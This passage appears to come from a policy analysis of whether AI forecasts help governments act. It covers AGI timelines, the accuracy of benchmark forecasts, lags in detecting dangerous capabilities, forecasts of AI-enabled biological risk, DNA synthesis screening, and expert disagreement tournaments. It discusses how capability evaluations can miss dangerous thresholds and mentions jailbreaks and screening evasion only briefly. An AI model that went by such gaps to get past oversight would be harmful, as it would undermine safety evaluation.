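| The same researchers | Machines fully automate human labour | 2116 |

Hassabis, Google's AI chief, says human-level AI could arrive by 2028 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). At the extreme, Croxton reports that some experts think superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities, could arrive as soon as 2027 (*'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026).

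In the last two rows, the same researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound nearly identical, which shows how much forecasts depend on wording. The spring 2026 dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To meet its definition of AGI, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and, using the experts' lower quartile, 20% by 2039.

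Most of these dates have moved closer. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2070. Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and ten months later he said two to three years, though the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

### The record on short-term progress

Many forecasts of AI test scores can now be checked against results, unlike forecasts of AGI. In late 2025, the institute's long-running panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, predicted how well the best AI would do in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems.

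1. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.
2. The survey closed on 20 December 2025.
3. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The result for 2026 will therefore be at least 19 points above the forecast, and AI reached the score expected for 2030 about five years early. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, the test had only 15 problems, so the forecast was off by about three problems. A reader pointed out that the four previous leading models had each solved one problem but had together solved three different ones, so the five that GPT-5.2 solved were a smaller advance than a jump from one to five.

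A newer forecast came into doubt even faster. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened on 20 April. Reaching 3.4 hours by December would require a doubling about every seven months, the average rate since 2019. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

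In both cases, the model behind the surprise was public before the survey closed. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the second survey opened. Some of the panel's error therefore came from not knowing what existing models could do, which faster testing could reduce.

Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 questions from its 2022 persuasion tournament. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same people overestimated progress on green hydrogen and carbon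 capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

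Forecasters who follow AI closely have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people with what happened. Half of them expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
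| Cybench, hacking exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted progress in mathematics and coding well but did badly on hacking, revenue and public concern, which are closer to what a government would want to know. Those who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-term accuracy was not clearly related to beliefs about long-term risk. A good record of predicting next year's test scores is therefore little help in choosing between a forecast of AGI in 2028 and one of AGI in 2050.

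The panel may soon be surprised again. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. The proof has passed independent technical checks, but the institute that awards the prize hasn't recognised it. Even if it does, a single early success can't show that the 60% forecast was wrong.

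### RAND's case for staying adaptable

If forecasters can't narrow down when AGI will arrive, governments can try to choose policies that don't depend on the date, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. They argue that better forecasting would still help adaptable institutions know when to adapt. Officials can use leading indicators to decide what to watch, and better tests to separate real gains in ability from flaws in measurement. Together, these help them see when to review a policy, even if nobody can predict the date.

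Policies differ in how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are worthwhile whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements that start soon make sense mainly if AGI is near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it is far off. Premature rules can also do harm by favouring large companies and preventing useful research, and the lost research cannot be measured.

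The RAND report synthesises existing work, and language models drafted most of it under the researchers' direction, so its value lies in its reasoning. One weakness is that a policy described as robust to different AGI timelines may still depend on them. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, also argues that most forecast updates don't affect decisions, but she leads the campaign group PauseAI US and favours an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. If AGI is 25 years away, starting that pause now could mean decades of lost benefits. The date hardly matters to the decision to train government testers, because training them costs so little by comparison.

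The RAND researchers also dismiss the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 as "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They were discussing Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who had pushed his own estimate back by about three years. They are right that the difference doesn't change when to start preparing, since preparation should start immediately in either case, but it does change what to build. When they were writing, in early 2026, a three-year project could still finish before 2030 but not before 2027. They concede elsewhere that many of their recommended preparations would not be ready in time on the shortest timelines.

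### Two decisions and a ten-year shift

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI would let unskilled attackers break into the old control equipment in a country's water system. The equipment is due for replacement by the end of 2036, and finishing by the end of 2028 would cost an extra $2 billion. If AGI arrives while the old equipment is in place, attacks will do $10 billion of damage, all of which new equipment would prevent. Under the cost-loss rule, the government should replace the equipment early if the chance of AGI arriving between 2029 and 2036 is above 20%.

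A forecast with a median of 2033 might give a 45% chance that AGI arrives in the years when hurrying would help. Hurrying would then save an expected $4.5 billion at a cost of $2 billion. A forecast with a median of 2043 might give only a 10% chance, which would reduce the expected savings to $1 billion, so the government should wait. This ten-year shift reverses the decision, but a three-year shift can matter even more. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2027, even hurried work would finish too late, but if it were certain to arrive in 2030, hurrying would save $8 billion after costs.

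Suppose the same government can employ a team to test AI models for $20 million a year, and that the team's findings would prevent an expected $30 million a year in harm from existing models alone. The team is worth hiring whether the median forecast for AGI is 2033 or 2043, and even if AGI never comes, so a better AGI forecast wouldn't change the decision.

The disagreement between Hassabis and the expert panel is about twice as large as the shift in this example, so decisions like the one about water equipment depend on whom a government believes. The government can reduce that dependence by first replacing the equipment that hackers can already attack, which is worth doing on any timeline.

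### When measurement falls behind

An adaptable government needs its indicators to move in time. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model why they might not. They treat danger as a single scale and the test result as the highest level that testers manage to demonstrate, which is a lower bound on what the system can do. If the true level is y and the threshold of concern is y*, the chance that testers have detected the crossing is

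P = 1 − exp(−r·(y − y*))

where r is the sensitivity of the tests, here assumed to be the same at every level. At the moment of crossing, y equals y* and the chance is zero, so in this model the warning always comes late. With r at 0.5, testers have a 39% chance of having noticed when the system is one unit past the threshold, and 86% at four units. Doubling the sensitivity raises the first figure to 63%.

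*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) considers the added problem of cost, using METR's data on AI and long tasks. It assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every seven months, and finds that the cost of running a test roughly doubles when the task is twice as long. A full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the model nearly always completes to those it nearly always fails, so the tasks must get longer as models improve. The cost of a full evaluation therefore also doubles about every seven months, which is more than threefold a year and about 380-fold over five years. An evaluator with a fixed budget would quickly fall behind unless running the models became cheaper at a similar rate.

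When money runs short, Bova's simulated evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Because those tasks are expensive, halving the budget only cuts the maximum task length by about half, but a dangerous new ability would show up in the tasks that were dropped. He then compares two ways of reading the results, with the threshold set at tasks that take a person about 290 hours.

- The weighted score adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. When the hardest tasks are missing, even a very capable model may score too low to trigger a warning. Detection came late in the simulations, and as budgets shrank it became more likely that it would not come at all before 2030.
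- The logistic method, which METR uses, fits a curve of success against task length and estimates from it the length at which the model would succeed half the time. It detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts.

This suggests that better analysis could remove much of the delay without a larger budget. But the simulation favours the logistic method, because Bova generated his simulated models' results from the same kind of curve that the method fits. Real models may behave less regularly on long tasks, and evaluators often lack data on those tasks, as AISI does for its longest cyber tests.

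Measurement can therefore be the bottleneck even if forecasters are skilled and officials are willing to act. Funding it would count as spending on forecasts, but it helps an adaptable government much more than another estimate of the AGI date, because it shows which threshold AI has already crossed. It still doesn't guarantee action. Bova and colleagues note that competition between AI companies can discourage investment in tests, and can also stop companies from acting on the results of good ones.

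The RAND researchers see a similar problem in government. They propose concrete triggers for rethinking policy, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Their caution is reasonable because a fixed response may not suit the circumstances. But if a trigger only starts a review, officials can still do nothing, so their willingness to act can remain the limiting factor.

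### Leicht's argument from short policy windows

Leicht argues in *Powerless Predictions* that prediction matters more in AI policy than in most fields, for three reasons. AI can advance enough to make a proposal obsolete while it is being written. Politicians have few fixed positions on AI, so an unexpected event can still change their minds. Advocates can usually overcome commercial and geopolitical pressure only for a short time after an event such as a first major misuse or visible job losses, and those who start preparing after such an event will usually be too late.

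Leicht argued in spring 2025, a month after *AI 2027* appeared, that many people make predictions and many lobby for policies, but almost nobody works out what the predictions mean for political strategy. He thought landmark forecasts like *AI 2027* had impressed outside readers but hardly changed the work of sympathetic policy organisations. One month is too short to judge *AI 2027* fairly. Elmore, writing within days of its release, valued it as a tool for outreach, which fits Leicht's description.

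Leicht blames a lack of foresight for four setbacks to the AI safety movement's work of 2023 and 2024.

| Setback | What advocates failed to foresee |
|---|---|
| International safety summits failed, which he attributes to France | Growing commercial use would change governments' incentives |
| President Trump repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI | Close ties to one party would polarise the issue |
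| California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models | Thresholds based on computing power would become less precise |
| Advocates lost credibility by exaggerating near-term harms | Companies had reasons to make models fairly resistant to misuse |

None of these required a better estimate of when AGI will arrive. SB 1047 is his best example of a case where advocates could have used a technical forecast, since researchers already knew that developers were getting more ability from the same computing power. But he claims only that the imprecise threshold contributed to the veto. The executive order's fate depended mostly on the 2024 election, because a new president can cancel a predecessor's orders. Advocates who foresaw this would have needed Congress to pass a law instead, and foresight alone would not have won them the votes.

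The fourth example has held up worst. In Epoch AI's survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. A higher rating doesn't prove harm, but the concerns look less exaggerated than they did when Leicht wrote.

The same survey gives some support to his first example. Even this unusually bullish group underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Advocates who made both errors would think their opponents weaker and their public support stronger than they were. The forecasts were for 2025, so they don't directly test what advocates believed in 2023. They also cast doubt on his claim that the movement's skill at prediction gives it a political advantage, since public opinion is one of the things it would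 most need to forecast well.

Leicht wants each policy organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first, for example, would build alliances with unions years in advance and accept becoming nearly irrelevant if misuse came first. A philanthropic funder can support several groups with different bets. A government has to deal with whatever happens, so the general preparation that RAND recommends suits it better.

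The two approaches are compatible because preparing for a policy window rarely requires knowing when it will open. Like the draft behind Britain's Coronavirus Bill, a draft law on AI incidents could be kept until needed, and would be just as useful in 2028 as in 2033. Forecasting what kind of event will open the window and what politicians will then want helps more than forecasting the date. Paying people to turn those forecasts into draft laws and alliances would mainly raise responsiveness, although Leicht presents it as a way to use predictions.

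### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike weather forecasts, AI forecasts can affect what they predict. A prediction that AGI is near can attract investors and researchers, who then bring it nearer, while a prediction that it is far off can reduce investment. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore called more or less self-fulfilling. It began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving, but the industry adopted it as a schedule, and firms worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to do so.

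This gives forecasters a reason to word their forecasts to influence their audience. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. An official who knows about this motive may discount the warning, but the motive doesn't make his forecast wrong. On Todd's scoring, company leaders have recently been less mistaken than superforecasters. A short timeline also doesn't settle what to do. Hassabis argues that wrong regulation is worse than none, while others would take the same dates as a reason to regulate immediately.

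Warnings about harm can prevent what they predict. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 possible attacks a 30% chance, and governments respond well enough to halve the risk. About 15 attacks then happen instead of 30, so she seems to have exaggerated, even though her warnings helped prevent about 15 more. If officials trust her less because of this, they will respond less to later warnings because their earlier response succeeded.

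Conditional forecasts reduce this problem. If she had said 30% without action and 15% with it, the 15 attacks would fit her forecast. They wouldn't fully confirm it, since nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened without the response. Officials would also have had an estimate of what their action would achieve, which a date for AGI doesn't give them. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for that reason, and suggest asking how AI's development would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

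## AI-enabled biological weapons: forecasts that name the response

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and skilled forecasters to estimate the risk of a large human-caused epidemic, how much AI could raise that risk, and how much particular safeguards would then lower it. This is the strongest example so far of forecasting that directly informs action, because it estimates the effects of measures that governments and companies could adopt. Since then, a laboratory trial has tested whether AI helps novices as much as many experts feared, and the United States has partly adopted one of the measures.

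### The 2025 study

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then revised that estimate for each of 13 possible advances in AI.

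| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing assumed about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, developers would keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and would protect them against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers.

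The troubleshooting test involves working out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

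The experts' answers are not fully consistent. They put the risk higher if AI did well on a test than if it enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, although the second outcome sounds far more alarming. The gap is small for a panel of 46, and a live influenza virus might not be able to start an epidemic. Still, the figures are probably only good enough for rough comparisons, such as whether safeguards would remove most of the added risk or hardly any of it.

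### What a conditional forecast adds

An official who hears only that the risk is 0.3% a year cannot tell whether a particular measure is worth adopting. The conditional forecast gives her a package of safeguards to consider and an estimate of its effect. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the safeguards would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, about nine-tenths of what AI had added. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year. In the cost-loss model, the averted share e would be 68%.

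She would still need to know how likely that scenario is. If its probability is 10%, the safeguards prevent 85 expected deaths a year from it. The study doesn't give the cost of the safeguards. The 0.4% figure is also for the whole package, so she can't use it to predict what DNA screening would achieve alone. Once she is convinced, somebody still has to draft the rules, pay for inspections and persuade legislators.

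The test result was also meant to give officials something to watch for, but later forecasters put the risk well below what the first panel had predicted for such a result. In a later survey, the institute asked 77 people about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. AI had by then matched the virologists, so the first panel's figures implied a risk of about 1.5%. The median answer was 0.3%, even though the new question also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second group may have held different views from the start, or not known about o3's result. The first panel may also have assumed that an AI that passed such a test would be much more useful in a real laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

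### A trial with laboratory novices

The later survey accompanied an experiment by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks, which was four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

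In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare this with the 77 forecasters' predictions.

| Median forecast of the share succeeding | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

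All three groups overestimated how much AI would help people use virology knowledge, whereas forecasters had earlier underestimated how well AI would do on a test of that knowledge. The virologists made the worst forecasts even though they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. However, the groups are too small to rank with confidence.

The trial doesn't rule out a useful amount of help from AI. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would require roughly 350 people in each group. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results across tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants with AI did somewhat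 better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through most procedures. But the team supplied the laboratory and materials, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could do the whole job alone.

The industry-backed Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and AI companies would welcome a finding of no effect. But the team registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

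The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Whether newer models would help more depends on what held the novices back. If they lacked manual skill, which is hard to learn from text, better answers might change little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which supports this explanation. But a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the transcripts, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

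When 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results, their median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The estimates also moved much closer together. In the first round, the middle half had ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. This convergence is some of the best evidence that better information creates agreement, although respondents also saw one another's forecasts, so some may have moved toward the group.

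The forecasters also said that if the trial were repeated with newer models, and 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They expected a much smaller effect, with 7% succeeding with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A larger repeat would be a better use of money than another survey, because it would replace the assumption behind many of the forecasts with a measurement. A government could also decide in advance which safeguards it would tighten if 25% of novices succeeded with AI.

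### What each mistake would cost

An official who believed in 2025 that AI wouldn't match top virologists until after 2030 could reasonably have put off preparing. Replacing a safeguard can take two and a half years, as the American rules on DNA screening show, so she might have started in 2028, three years after a model had matched them on a test.

The opposite mistake would lead her to spend too much. Suppose governments together would pay up to $5 million (an invented figure) to prevent one death. If AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, as the first panel's answer about the virology test implied, removing that added risk is worth up to $6 billion a year. If AI adds only 0.1 points, removing it is worth up to $500 million a year. Keeping the best models away from most biologists would cost perhaps $2 billion a year in lost research,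 which would be well worth it in the first case but not in the second.

The trial could also mislead her if she took a result about mid-2025 models and beginners as proof that AI poses no biological risk. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. It also didn't test trained scientists, who are better at noticing wrong answers and asking for better ones. So the forecasts are too uncertain to justify the most expensive restrictions, but the uncertainty matters less for cheap safeguards.

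### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA online from specialised companies, and some now make it themselves with benchtop machines. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA. If a concern remains, the supplier can refuse the order and report it. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

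*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening guidance back to 2010, when it was voluntary. Governments had therefore already known about screening for 15 years when the 2025 forecasts added an estimate of how much it might help alongside safeguards in the models.

| | Latest position | Who must comply | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy issued on 5 November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Due in August 2025; full force in October 2027 |
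| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in October 2024 | Nobody | Ministers were considering legislation in August 2026 |
| European Union | Screening included in a Commission proposal by January 2026 | Nobody unless the EU adopts it | Depends on Parliament and member states |

The American delay came after the government had written a rule. Under the framework described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that screened. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the order behind it, and in May he gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to ask whether a new version existed (Ossoff, 2026). *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October 2026 that suppliers would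 have to meet a new federal standard in 11 days and still had no guidance on how to do so.

The new U.S. DNA screening policy arrived 15 months late. It is stronger than the old one, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers will have to use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST will test whether suppliers catch dangerous orders. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later president can change it.

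Officials had the knowledge and legal authority for this part of the response, since they had a framework to revise and could attach conditions to federal grants without a new law. The advocacy group ARI (2026) notes that the administration's own AI Action Plan includes screening, so opposition to screening doesn't explain the delay. The White House could also have kept the old rule fully in force until the new one was ready. Its failure to do so suggests the work had low priority, although a shortage of technical staff may have contributed.

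NIST may now lack the capacity to carry out its duties under the policy, which are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move to verified screening but says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. A donor who wanted the policy to work could do more by paying for independent testing of suppliers than for another estimate of the risk.

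Covering private customers as well would take an act of Congress. One Senate bill, described in AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, and would check compliance through audits and tests by people posing as attackers. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and major American suppliers support legislation because responsible firms now compete with firms that avoid the cost of screening. NTI hopes that Congress will pass a combined bill early in its next term. Almost everyone who would have to comply or vote has heard the warning, so the remaining obstacle is Congress's unwillingness to give the bill time ahead of other business.

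In Britain, disagreement about the size of the risk may have played a larger part. The UK government says that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk", which is a reason to prefer voluntary guidance. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites an analysis that puts the security benefit for the UK at about £3.50 for every £1 spent on screening. If benefits rise and fall with the risk, screening would still pay for itself if the risk were a third of what the analysts assumed. The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% after the laboratory trial wouldn't reverse that conclusion. But someone who thought the risk was 60 times lower than the analysts did would reject screening, and the lower-quartile forecast was that far below the median.

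A credible forecast could therefore help in Britain, because officials might change their minds about a cheap measure if they came to believe the risk was moderate instead of tiny. They seem to be doing so. The science department invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think-tank, to present its own cost-benefit analysis of British screening, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). By August, ministers were considering a legal requirement to screen, according to unnamed people quoted in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

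The European Commission has proposed mandatory screening as part of a wider biotechnology law, but member states and the European Parliament still have to agree. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares mandatory screening with voluntary guidance and with conditions on EU research funding, which is roughly the US approach. Europe may get some of the benefit before the law passes. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers.

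None of this amounts to the legal requirement across major economies that the institute's experts assumed when they estimated a risk of 0.4% for 2028. Even the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for less, with a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). An official who used the 0.4% figure to plan for 2028 would be relying on protection that probably won't exist.

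The response was much faster when the warning went straight to people who could fix the problem. In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests. Screening companies had released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The companies had only needed to learn of the flaw, because they owned the software, had a commercial reason to repair it, and didn't need anyone's permission. Each new AI design method may require another repair, so somebody will have to keep paying for repairs.

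### Safeguards inside the AI models

AI developers can act almost as quickly on their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their major models against two levels of danger. *AI and biological risk* compares the two companies' definitions, which are similar. At the lower level, a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make or obtain a dangerous weapon. OpenAI calls this "High" and Anthropic calls it CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. At the higher level, "Critical" or CBRN-4, a model could substantially help experts develop new kinds of threat.

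OpenAI moved its rating to High in 2025, the same year that novices in the trial got little measurable help. The rating may have been premature for beginners, but a company can't wait for an eight-week experiment every time it releases a model. An overly cautious rating leads filters to refuse some harmless questions from biologists, but the company can loosen the filters if evidence shows that they are too strict. Developers were able to act and at least somewhat willing, but they lacked a reliable way to tell when a model had become dangerous in the hands of a novice. Better measurement would help them directly, and the institute's claim to have informed companies' safety policies is at least plausible in this case.

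The trial didn't measure how well the filters work, because participants used models without them. A company's filters don't affect models that its competitors let anyone download. The institute assumed in its package that all the most advanced models would stay proprietary, which no single developer can ensure.

Screening DNA orders covers some of that gap. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a law to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). This was easy for them to request, since most of the work would fall on DNA suppliers, but leading suppliers signed too.

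Both kinds of safeguard could fail, and synthetic DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 also quotes, wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals. Hospitals need that preparation for natural outbreaks anyway, so much of it would be worthwhile whether the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic is 0.2% or 1.5%.

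## Expert panels and the International AI Safety Report: does agreement lead to action?

Forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results of a laboratory trial. Supporters of forecasting hope that better forecasts would similarly bring experts into agreement on AI as a whole, and that governments would act on what the experts agreed. Spending on better forecasts would then also make governments more responsive to warnings. Researchers have twice tested whether forecasting can produce agreement, by having people who disagree about AI argue with each other for weeks or months.

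### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, and of a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other participants' forecasts.

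| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI (AI experts only) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI (AI experts only) | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

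Some participants blamed the format. They argued in written comment threads with mostly anonymous team-mates. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week, and by then he had basically forgotten the question. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to a commenter on the results, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

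Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. People who weigh evidence impartially should move closer to agreement when they share it. But forecasts for 2100 won't be scored for decades, so participants could look for confirming evidence with little risk of embarrassment. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), two of whom were among its organisers, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing forecasts of existential risk that anyone can act on, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

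### A second attempt with fewer people

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the method adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The researchers recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, participants debated online, met opponents in video calls and summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

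Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The final estimates still differed by a factor of about 170.

Events outside the discussions caused some of that small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which made action seem more likely.

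Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

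These results count against funding more forecasts to settle the argument over long-run AI risk. The participants themselves judged near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities to be weak tests of who was right. Open Philanthropy funded a million-dollar panel on those same subjects. Its results probably won't bring these two groups together, though the panel may be worth its price for other reasons.

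### What locating the disagreement is good for

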